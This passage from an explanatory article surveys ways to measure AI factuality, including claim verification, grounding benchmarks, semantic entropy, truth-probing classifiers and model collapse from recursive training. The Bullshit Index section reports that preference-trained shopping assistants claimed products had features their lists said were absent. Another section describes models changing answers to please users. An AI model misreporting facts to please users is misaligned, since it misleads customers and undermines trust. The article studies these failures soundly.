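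The scores also depended on $K$. One pool of models included five versions of FAITH, whose very short answers lowered the median number of claims per biography to 5. With $K$ set to 5, the base model's biographies scored 0.442. With a $K$ of 29, taken from a single model, the same biographies scored 0.331. Adding one more training run to the pool raised $K$ only from 20 to 23, but FactGRPO's gain on biographies was no longer statistically significant.

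When the researchers replaced web search with each person's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points, from 35.1% to 14.0% for the base model. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and few others. The ranking of the methods also changed, with FactGRPO moving from slightly below the base model to significantly above it.

Neither source is clearly the right one, because a Wikipedia article omits many true details and a web search returns pages of very uneven quality, some written by AI. The gap may also help explain why Jafari and colleagues measured a precision of only 8.0% for the same Llama model when they checked biographies against documents retrieved from Wikipedia.

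The first step, extracting the claims, was also noisy. When the researchers scored the same answers twice, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

Finally, two of the authors labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing the program's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims that both could judge. On those, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Its precision scores are therefore probably too low. If the same rates held for every biography claim, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true figure of about 57%:

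$$0.35 \times 0.97 + 0.65 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57.$$

This is only a rough guide, since the 97% and 65% exclude the harder claims on which the annotators disagreed. Such a bias matters less when a tester compares two models, if the program makes the same mistakes about both. But the program will probably reject more true claims from a model that writes about more obscure subjects.

### Checking against a supplied document

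The search for evidence disappears if the user supplies the document and asks the model to rely on it alone. The tester then needs only to check entailment, meaning whether the document alone justifies the claim. For the newspaper article that misprints the date of Helvig's first bridge, the results would be:

| Claim | Relation to the article | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Helvig designed her first bridge in 1985 | The article entails it | Pass |
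| Helvig designed her first bridge in 1958 | The article contradicts it | Fail |
| Helvig taught evening classes | The article does not mention it | Fail |

The Grounding test in the FACTS suite works on this principle. It has 1,719 prompts, half of them private (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, from a field such as medicine, law or finance, and a request for a summary, explanation or rewrite. The model must answer using only the document.

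An answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it. This standard is much stricter than claim precision. If an answer contains 20 claims and each has a 98% chance of being grounded, independently of the others, the whole answer passes only about two-thirds of the time.

Graders also fail answers that avoid the request. For example, a model asked to summarise the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a report could write that wind energy is "renewable and clean" but "has some challenges too". The report supports both claims, but the answer is too vague to be useful.

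The newest published scores are from December 2025, when Cheng and colleagues updated the test, so none of the models released in 2026 is among them:

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5, which it succeeded, although the scores don't show why.

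The graders are a serious weakness. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge every answer, and the score is the average of their verdicts. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, of which people had judged 252 grounded and 68 not. The published rates imply these counts:

| Grader | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers wrongly failed, of 252 | Overall pass rate |
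|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 64% |
| Human raters | – | – | 79% |

A grader that passed every answer would have agreed with people more often than either model did, but it would have been useless. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose graders by a measure that gives equal weight to the answers people passed and the answers they failed. Still, the two graders passed an average of about 70% of the answers in this sample, compared with 79% for the human raters, before any answers were failed for avoiding the request.

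The leaderboard also ranks both graders, and models tend to favour their own outputs. Using graders from two companies reduces this bias but does not remove it.

A grader's verdicts also depend on its instructions. While developing the first version of the test, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven sets of instructions with GPT-4o. With one set, it accepted 98% of the ungrounded answers. With another, it accepted only 18% of them but wrongly failed 39% of the grounded ones.

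Even perfect graders would pass a faithful summary of a false document, such as one that repeats the newspaper's incorrect 1985. Jacovi and colleagues intended this. Their rules forbid a model from using outside knowledge, even when it conflicts with the document. That is the right rule for someone who wants to know what a contract or a medical study says, but a high score doesn't show that a model would notice a mistake in its source.

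The overall FACTS score is the average of the grounding, image, memory and web search tests, which measure very different abilities. In the search test, all models use the same search engine to answer questions that usually take several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 73.2% on this test but 30.6% on the memory test, so its average of 51.3% is a poor measure of either ability. Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 of the suite's examples, and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, runs the tests and keeps the rest private.

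### An audit by journalists

People still do some of this checking themselves. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised one of the largest human audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

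These percentages count whole answers, so 20% of answers could have an accuracy problem even if a much smaller share of their claims were false. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, since AI assistants use their reporting and compete with them for readers. But the journalists could catch false attributions that VeriScore would miss. If an assistant makes a true statement and attributes it to a broadcaster that never reported it, a search will support the statement, and VeriScore may never extract the attribution as a separate claim.

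## Comparing what a model says with what it is confident of

Checking a claim takes evidence, which may be unavailable for an obscure fact. Some tests instead use signals from the model itself. If a model gives a different year each time someone asks about Marta Helvig's first bridge, a tester can tell that most of those years are wrong without knowing that the answer is 1958.

### Asking the same question ten times

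Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to one question (ten in most of the experiments), with some randomness in the choice of each token.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a second language model decides.
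3. Calculate the entropy of the groups. This is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread out.

For a question $x$ and possible meanings $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x),$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer has meaning $c$. A tester who can see the token probabilities adds up those of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. A tester who can't see them uses each group's share of the samples instead. This version performed about as well, and it works on closed models.

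Suppose that seven of ten answers mean 1958, in various wordings, and three mean 1962. The entropy is then

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0. An even split between two years would have an entropy of 0.69, and ten different years would have an entropy of 2.30. Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can word one answer in many ways. If all ten answers meant 1958 but no two used the same words, an entropy based on wording would also be 2.30.

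Farquhar and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning (0.5 is guessing). The grouping sometimes failed, as when a model gave the launch of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The method counted these as two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

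Three later evaluations used newer but still small models. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge which answers were right, after finding that the usual measure of word overlap with a reference answer often didn't match human judgments. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) and *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) both used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

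| Evaluation | Model | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Progress*, average of three question sets | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.71 |
| Phillips and colleagues, TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 0.84 |
| | Ministral 8B | 0.82 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 |
| *Does the Ranking Hold?*, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.89 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 |

Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.88 in one evaluation and 0.69 in another, on questions from the same source. The lower score comes from only 200 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.86, so studies this small can't rank methods reliably.

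Simple methods also did about as well as complex ones. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, comparing the words in the sampled answers scored 0.84 for the Llama model and 0.87 for the Qwen model, statistically tied with semantic entropy. In short trivia answers, different words usually mean a different answer, so grouping by meaning adds little. *The Illusion of Progress* found that even answer length could match or beat more complex methods.

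A developer could use semantic entropy to decide when a model should abstain, much as a scoring rule can set a confidence threshold below which it should abstain. When Phillips and colleagues tried this with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based methods could not bring the error rate among answered questions down to 15% unless the model answered almost nothing. They found one reason for such failures with Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, where many wrong answers had an entropy of almost exactly zero, as did many right ones.

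### The Bullshit Index

A model can also assert something to which it assigns a low probability. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a measure of this, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to its truth. For each statement, they compare the model's measured belief $p$, which is the probability it assigns to the statement being true, with its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is

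$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims. The average belief is $\mu_1$ for statements claimed to be true and $\mu_0$ for those claimed to be false, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements claimed to be true. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they hardly depend on them at all.

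The table gives invented beliefs about Helvig and four patterns of claims that a model might make:

| Statement | True? | Belief | Follows belief | Reverses belief | Ignores belief | Mostly "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was an engineer | Yes | 0.9 | True | False | True | True |
| Her first bridge dates from 1985 | No | 0.8 | True | False | False | True |
| Her first bridge was in Kristiansund | Yes | 0.7 | True | False | True | True |
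| She was Swedish | No | 0.3 | False | True | True | True |
| Her first bridge dates from 1958 | Yes | 0.2 | False | True | False | True |
| Her first bridge was in Oslo | No | 0.1 | False | True | True | False |
| **Bullshit Index** | | | **0.04** | **0.04** | **1.00** | **0.42** |

When claims follow beliefs, $\mu_1$ is 0.8, $\mu_0$ is 0.2, $\sigma$ is about 0.31 and $q$ is 0.5. The correlation is therefore about 0.96, and the index is 0.04.

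A consistent liar, which always claims the opposite of what it believes, gets the same low score because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation. Liang and colleagues check the sign separately, and a value of $r$ near −1 indicates lying. The index also deliberately ignores accuracy, because it is meant to separate honest mistakes from indifference to the truth. The model whose claims follow its beliefs gets the date of the bridge wrong twice and still scores 0.04. However, the index is undefined for a model that calls every statement true, even though this is an extreme case of indifference.

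### The index before and after preference training

Liang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as shopping assistants, before and after preference training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a customer who could see the prices of three products asked which had a required feature, such as a HEPA filter in a vacuum cleaner. Only the assistant had the list of features.

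The researchers measured the model's belief by asking it separately whether the product had the feature. The model had to answer 1 for yes or 2 for no, and they recorded the probabilities of those tokens. To identify the claim, they used another language model to classify the assistant's reply as saying that the feature was present, absent or uncertain.

The index rose from 0.379 before the training to 0.665 after it. The researchers also took the cheapest product in each scenario and varied what the assistant's list said about the required feature. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B then claimed that the product had it:

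| What the list said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature is absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the training changed what the model reported more than what it could tell from the list. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that preference training can raise human approval without raising accuracy. The experiment is strong evidence about this reward, but the facts were in the prompt, so it shows little about facts that a model has to recall. The belief question also required a yes or no answer even when the list didn't mention the feature.

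The index is harder to interpret when a model's beliefs barely vary. In other scenarios, the prompt told the assistant about a drawback, such as an investment fund's high risks, and whether the assistant disclosed it counted as the claim. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987. If a model assigns nearly every drawback a probability close to 1, its beliefs vary too little for its claims to track them, and even a fairly candid assistant could score near 1. Liang and colleagues mention a possible ceiling effect.

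A model's Bullshit Index may also depend on whether the tester measures belief by stated confidence or by token probabilities. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models stated their confidence in an answer and later decided whether to give it to a user. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, whereas adjusted token probabilities tracked correctness.

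### Classifiers trained on activations

Testers with access to a model's internals can look for a signal there. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for many statements already labelled true or false, and fit a simple classifier to them. A common choice is logistic regression, which estimates

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

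where $h$ is the list of activations, and the training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. This takes an answer key for the training statements, but the classifier can then score statements that nobody has checked. It is useful only if it works on topics and kinds of falsehood that were not in its training set.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained classifiers on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each classifier scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. The researchers then asked the model science and mathematics questions, and asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. But classifiers trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer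 to please the user.

A classifier trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on each of them. The activations therefore contain a widely shared signal, but training on ordinary facts alone doesn't find it. A tester would have to anticipate the kinds of falsehood that matter and include examples of each in the training data.

The tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot seems to make transfer harder. Classifiers trained on all the statements except the ethical ones scored 0.74 on answers changed to please the user in the base version of the 70B model, and 0.62 in the chat version.

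Wording also affects how well a classifier separates true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new classifiers on the altered statements, so unfamiliar wording could not be the only reason for a failure. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the wording became less like ordinary text, even for questions that the model answered correctly. A classifier might therefore separate 1958 from 1962 in a fluent sentence about Helvig but not in a clumsy one. If a later model wrote in a different style, its classifier scores could change even if its knowledge stayed the same.

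A small change in grammar can reverse a classifier's true and false labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained classifiers on simple positive statements and tested them on negated versions. Classifiers that used activations from some early layers labeled almost every true statement false and every false one true, while those that used activations from the middle layers transferred well to the negated statements.

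### Guesses and learned falsehoods

A guess is an answer a model gives when it has little or no information about a fact. A learned falsehood is a false statement it has picked up from its training text. If the newspaper's misprint had spread across the web, a model might give 1985 as the date of Helvig's first bridge as consistently as it gives the capital of France. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes "transient" hallucinations, which vary from sample to sample, from "stubborn" ones, which do not.

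| What the model has | Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Claim matches belief? | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right date | 1958 ten times | 0 | Yes | None |
| No information, so it guesses | Five years, twice each | 1.61 | Weakly | High entropy |
| The right date, but it lies | 1962 ten times | 0 | No | Negative correlation |
| A learned falsehood | 1985 ten times | 0 | Yes | None |

Semantic entropy and the Bullshit Index give the same results for a wrong date that a model has learned as for the right one, because the model can be consistent, confident, and sincere in the index's sense about either. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy is not suited to detecting consistent errors learned from training data.

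Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the difference. They sampled 15 answers to each of many science and trivia questions, and separated wrong answers that kept the same meaning every time from those that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two sets of questions:

| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
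| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Classifier trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy scores low on repeated errors partly by definition, because an answer that never varies has almost no entropy. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct for this by sorting errors by whether at least two of three short answers agreed, then measuring how much the full responses varied in wording and in meaning. The gap in AUROC between the two groups shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but it remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set. For three of the four models, most errors were repeated ones.

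The classifiers lost less than semantic entropy, so activations seem to contain some information about repeated errors that sampling misses. Phillips and colleagues saw the same pattern among answers with zero entropy, where their classifier often gave wrong answers a higher risk score than correct ones. Combining the classifier with entropy also generally worked better than using entropy alone.

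A model can repeat an error without having learned it. When asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model in Darshan and colleagues' study answered baseball three times, although the correct answer is football. The model may have learned this somewhere, or it may have made the same guess each time.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, offer a way to find the firmest errors. They reworded each question, varied the instructions and looked for any version that produced the right answer or an admission of uncertainty. Of the questions that two small models first got wrong, 36% produced neither. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", this fell to 4%, so most of the persistent errors were not firm. (Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors "confabulations", a word that Farquhar and colleagues use for nearly the opposite,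 wrong answers that vary at random.)

Learned falsehoods are probably more common among the remaining 4%. Seven uncertainty-based detection methods, not including semantic entropy, missed an average of 50.4% of the errors in this group, though results varied widely between methods. They missed 35.9% of the errors that a rewording could correct.

These weaknesses may matter more in larger models. In the Qwen and Llama families, Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while the number of errors repeated across samples stayed about the same or rose slightly. A growing share of the remaining errors would therefore be the kind that sampling misses. The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters, and Phillips and colleagues warn that leading models may fail in different ways.

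### When one model's guess becomes another's fact

Learned falsehoods matter especially when models train on earlier models' outputs, because one model's guess can end up in the next one's training text. Suppose a model answers the question about Helvig's bridge ten times, giving 1962 four times, the correct 1958 three times, and three other years once each. Its semantic entropy is 1.42, a clear warning. If 1962 then appears often enough in a second model's training text, that model may answer 1962 every time.

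| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.42 | 0 |

If a model became more certain from one training generation to the next without becoming more accurate, a tester who tracked only its certainty would record an improvement. The Bullshit Index would also miss the problem, because the later model's claim would match its measured belief. A calibration test could detect it, but only with an answer key.

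This is an inference from how the tests work. Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors may come from misconceptions in the training text or biases from tuning, but they did not establish the cause.

Their remedy was to add a classifier trained on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answers. This raised the scores on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the classifiers were tested on the question set they had trained on. It works because different models tend to make different mistakes. Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error every time on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B did the same on only 9.6% of them. But if both models had trained on the same earlier model's outputs, they could share its false date, and the second model would be much less useful as a check. Comparison with outside evidence, which *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) calls the most direct way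 to detect errors of this kind, would still work if the evidence did not come from the same outputs.

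## How training on model outputs loses rare facts

A later model can lose the date of Marta Helvig's first bridge even if no earlier model gives a false one. If an earlier model never happens to write "1958", a model trained only on its outputs can't learn the date. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this problem, called model collapse, widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define it as a degenerative process in which one model's outputs enter the training data of the next, which then learns a distorted picture of the original data. In early collapse, models lose information about the tails of the data, meaning its rare cases. In late collapse, their outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

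The process is a loop:

1. A developer fits a model to a corpus (a body of text) that people wrote.
2. The model generates a new corpus.
3. The developer fits a new model to the generated corpus.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. Each round is one training generation.

The general description allows a mixture of old and new data, but the proofs assume that each corpus comes entirely from the newest model. (The article first misprinted this condition, and Shumailov and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2025) fixed it.)

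Three kinds of error can build up when each model trains on the previous one's outputs. The main one is sampling error, because a finite corpus leaves some things out by chance. Another comes from limited capacity, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. On its own, limited capacity adds error only once, since the second model can represent the first one's outputs exactly. The third is optimisation error, which comes from the training procedure. It may settle on slightly wrong probabilities even with unlimited data and a large enough model. These errors also interact, since a more flexible model may represent the data better but may also reproduce the noise more closely.

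### The odds for a fact that appears once

Sampling error alone can remove a fact. Suppose that the original corpus gives the date of Helvig's bridge once, that every generated corpus is the same size as the original, and that each model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in its training text. The first generated corpus will then contain the date once on average, but the actual number varies. If it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the chance that the date is missing is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%.

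For later generations, assume that each surviving copy independently leads to a Poisson number of copies in the next corpus, again with a mean of one, and that the date has no outside source. It survives $k$ generations if at least one of its copies in the first generated corpus survives the other $k-1$. The probability is therefore

$$s_1 = 1 - e^{-1}, \qquad s_k = 1 - e^{-s_{k-1}},$$

which gives 63% for the first generation, 47% for the second and 37% for the third.

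Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved a general version of this formula for a fact that starts with any number of copies:

| Copies in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 3 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 86% |

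The time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to the number of times it appeared in the original corpus. It does not depend on the size of the corpus, so a larger corpus protects a fact only if it contains more mentions of that fact.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) compares the process with genetic drift, in which a rare gene variant can disappear from a small population even though nothing selects against it. For a fact that starts with one copy, the expected number of copies stays at one. After three generations, 63% of these facts are gone, and the rest have an average of 2.7 copies each.

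Drift doesn't favour true versions of a fact over false ones either. Suppose every corpus gives the date of the bridge four times, and the first gives it as 1958 three times and as 1985, the newspaper's misprint, once. Because each new corpus is copied from only four mentions, one date eventually displaces the other. The chance that the misprint is the date that remains equals its initial share, one in four.

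### Why grammar outlasts dates

Common grammatical patterns appear millions of times in a large corpus, so on these odds a model could lose a great many facts before it started to write badly. Riis describes this process in n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. When such a model has no record of a particular sequence, it backs off and predicts from a shorter one. For example, if "Helvig's first bridge, in" has disappeared from the training text, the model continues from "bridge, in" and may well write "Oslo". The sentence is still fluent, but it now gives a location that could appear in a sentence about any Norwegian engineer.

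Language also changes, though more slowly. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compare repeated training on model outputs with the way a language passes from one group of learners to the next. Each learner hears a limited sample and fills the gaps according to their own biases, so regular forms gradually replace rare irregular ones. When they tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters, "wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" lasted until the tenth. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared before simple sentences with a subject, verb and object. The experiment followed linguistic forms rather than facts, but it supports the idea that what lasts depends largely on frequency.

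The survival example treats a model as a perfect table of counts, but neural networks don't work exactly like one. A network may infer a missing fact from related ones. If the text still includes the facts that Helvig was born in 1931 and designed her first bridge at 27, a model could work out the date, 1958. But it can't recover an arbitrary date without such clues, and it may fail to learn a date it has seen only once.

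Developers often set a model to favour its most likely words, which makes rare facts even rarer in its output. But many developers start training from an existing network instead of an untrained one, and the existing network's weights may still contain those facts.

A network also gives some probability to statements that were never in the original text, so it doesn't simply leave a gap where a fact used to be. Once 1958 is gone, the model can only guess or abstain, as in Kalai and colleagues' birthday example. The figures of 63%, 47% and 37% therefore illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't be used to forecast how a real model will behave.

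### Replacing old text or adding to it

The example also discards the original corpus after the first round, which no developer needs to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each generation with keeping all of it and adding the new. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error after $n$ generations is

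$$E_{\text{replace}} = E_1 n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1,$$

where $E_1$ is the error of the first model. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 100, but accumulation has multiplied it by only about 1.64. The reason is that the batch from generation $i$ makes up only a fraction $1/i$ of the data at that point, and the effect of its noise on the squared error shrinks with the square of that fraction. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the result to a wider family of statistical models.

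The error of small language models likewise rose under replacement but not under accumulation. However, accumulation may not preserve rare details. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on faces in the same study and accumulated the data, the error rose only slowly and the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

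Accumulation keeps the one original mention of Helvig's bridge in the archive, but it doesn't guarantee the mention a constant share. The chance that none of the first three models writes the date is

$$e^{-(1 + 1/2 + 1/3)} \approx 16\%.$$

The archive's four corpora would then contain one copy of the date between them. A developer who could train on only a random quarter of the archive would have a one in four chance of including the date. If that sample missed it, a later developer could still find it by drawing a different one.

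Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, think this mixture of accumulating and sampling is closest to real practice. Published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models suggest that developers reuse old data and add new text from the web. There is little evidence for recent models, because developers have mostly not described their training data in detail since 2023.

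### Can a small share of synthetic text do harm?

Error that stays within a limit can still be higher than it needs to be. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues studied regression and simplified neural networks trained on a mix of real and synthetic data. They found an extra error term that generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its training data grow.

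A simple case shows how so little could matter. Suppose that a researcher estimates an average from $N$ measurements, and that a share $p$ of them are synthetic and all too high by one unit. If ordinary measurements have a variance of 1, the squared error of the estimate is about

$$\frac{1}{N} + p^2.$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, the second term is one millionth. It is negligible with a thousand measurements, but with a million it is as large as the first term, and beyond that more data helps little. The limit depends on how wrong the synthetic data is, so accurate synthetic data would do much less damage.

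Dohmatob and colleagues found that larger models are generally harmed more when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data, although this trend can reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly.

These results are compatible with the work on accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error stays bounded over generations, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether the error keeps falling as the corpus grows.

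### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Much of the dispute over model collapse comes from differences of this kind. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. The examples in the table imagine a model that writes engineers' biographies:

| Definition | Example |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data rises catastrophically | The model can no longer predict ordinary biographies |
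| Average error rises at all | It predicts them slightly worse than a model trained only on real ones |
| Average error grows without limit | The error eventually passes any level, however high |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | All the biographies become nearly identical |
| The benefit of extra data changes | Doubling the number of biographies helps less than before |
| Whole groups disappear or merge | Railway engineers turn into bridge engineers |
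| Rare data disappear | The date of Helvig's first bridge is gone |
| Invented data appear | Helvig acquires a bridge in Oslo |

Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows model collapse. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers counted this as collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because it had stopped rising.

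Schaeffer and colleagues then asked which studies resemble the way leading companies train their models. They expect computing power, the amount of data and its quality to keep rising, and synthetic text to accumulate alongside human text. They conclude that under those conditions average error will not rise catastrophically or without limit, and that the worst forecasts depend on developers throwing away all their old data. They do expect models to lose rare data, but they can't say how much or how quickly.

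They also calculated how many generations the simple sampling model would take to reach total collapse, the point at which only one outcome is left. The number is proportional to the size of the corpus and to its entropy, a measure of its variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. This is a good answer to predictions that AI models will become useless, but in the same kind of model, a fact with one copy has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

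### Changing the odds

Whether a fact lasts depends on how many copies each existing copy leaves, on average, in the next model's training text. In the basic example the number is exactly one. Small changes to it make a large difference:

| Average copies left by each copy | Survives 1 generation | 2 generations | 3 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 18% | 9% | 0% |
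| 1 | 63% | 47% | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% | 81% | 80% |

One way to reach the bottom row is to make each generated corpus twice as large as the one before. When estimating an average, for instance, this keeps the error below twice that of the first estimate from real data, but the tenth generated corpus would have to be about a thousand times the size of the original. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) proved a related result in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* for a broad class of statistical models trained only on synthetic data. The error stays within a limit if the corpus grows faster than linearly with the number of generations, and biased methods need even faster growth.

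Filtering takes fewer resources, and it can reduce or worsen the loss of rare facts. Suppose a model generates twice as much text as the developer needs, containing on average two copies of the true date of Helvig's bridge. If a filter discards half the text but always keeps the true date, the average stays at two. If it discards half at random, the average falls to one, the same as without the extra text. If it prefers typical text and discards three-quarters of the sentences about obscure engineers, the average falls to a half.

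Riis reaches a similar conclusion in theory. If people publish whatever the models generate, the public record ends up with no more structure than a short-context model can reproduce, but deeper structure can last if people select for quality, correctness or novelty. Guo and colleagues tested this kind of selection by keeping 70% of the generated passages in each round. Sentence structure stayed systematic when a larger model chose the best passages, but keeping a random 70% worked no better than not filtering.

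That larger model scored passages by whether a reader could extract information from them, whether they were consistent, and how well a summary preserved their content. None of these criteria requires a passage to be true, so a clear and consistent biography that dated the bridge to 1962 could pass. Checking claims against outside evidence would catch the error. But even a perfect check can only filter outputs, so it can't restore a date that none of them contains.

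New human text can restore information that the loop has lost. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) points out that a loop built on one fixed set of real data can never contain more information than that set. The paper therefore studies a loop in which the developer collects new real data for each generation and combines it with the previous model's outputs.

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is in some cases about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. When the task is to estimate an average, this weighting reduces the long-run error to about 62% of what the newest real batch would give alone. The synthetic data help because they carry information from earlier real batches that the developer no longer has. New real text can restore a single lost fact only if it mentions that fact. A new biography of Helvig could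 restore the date, but no amount of news about other people would.

Another company's model could also restore the date if it had learned it from a private archive. In both theory and experiments, Vu and colleagues found that models can pick up concepts from one another's outputs, but also become more alike. Both facts and mistakes that spread between models are then more likely to persist.

### What this means for frontier models

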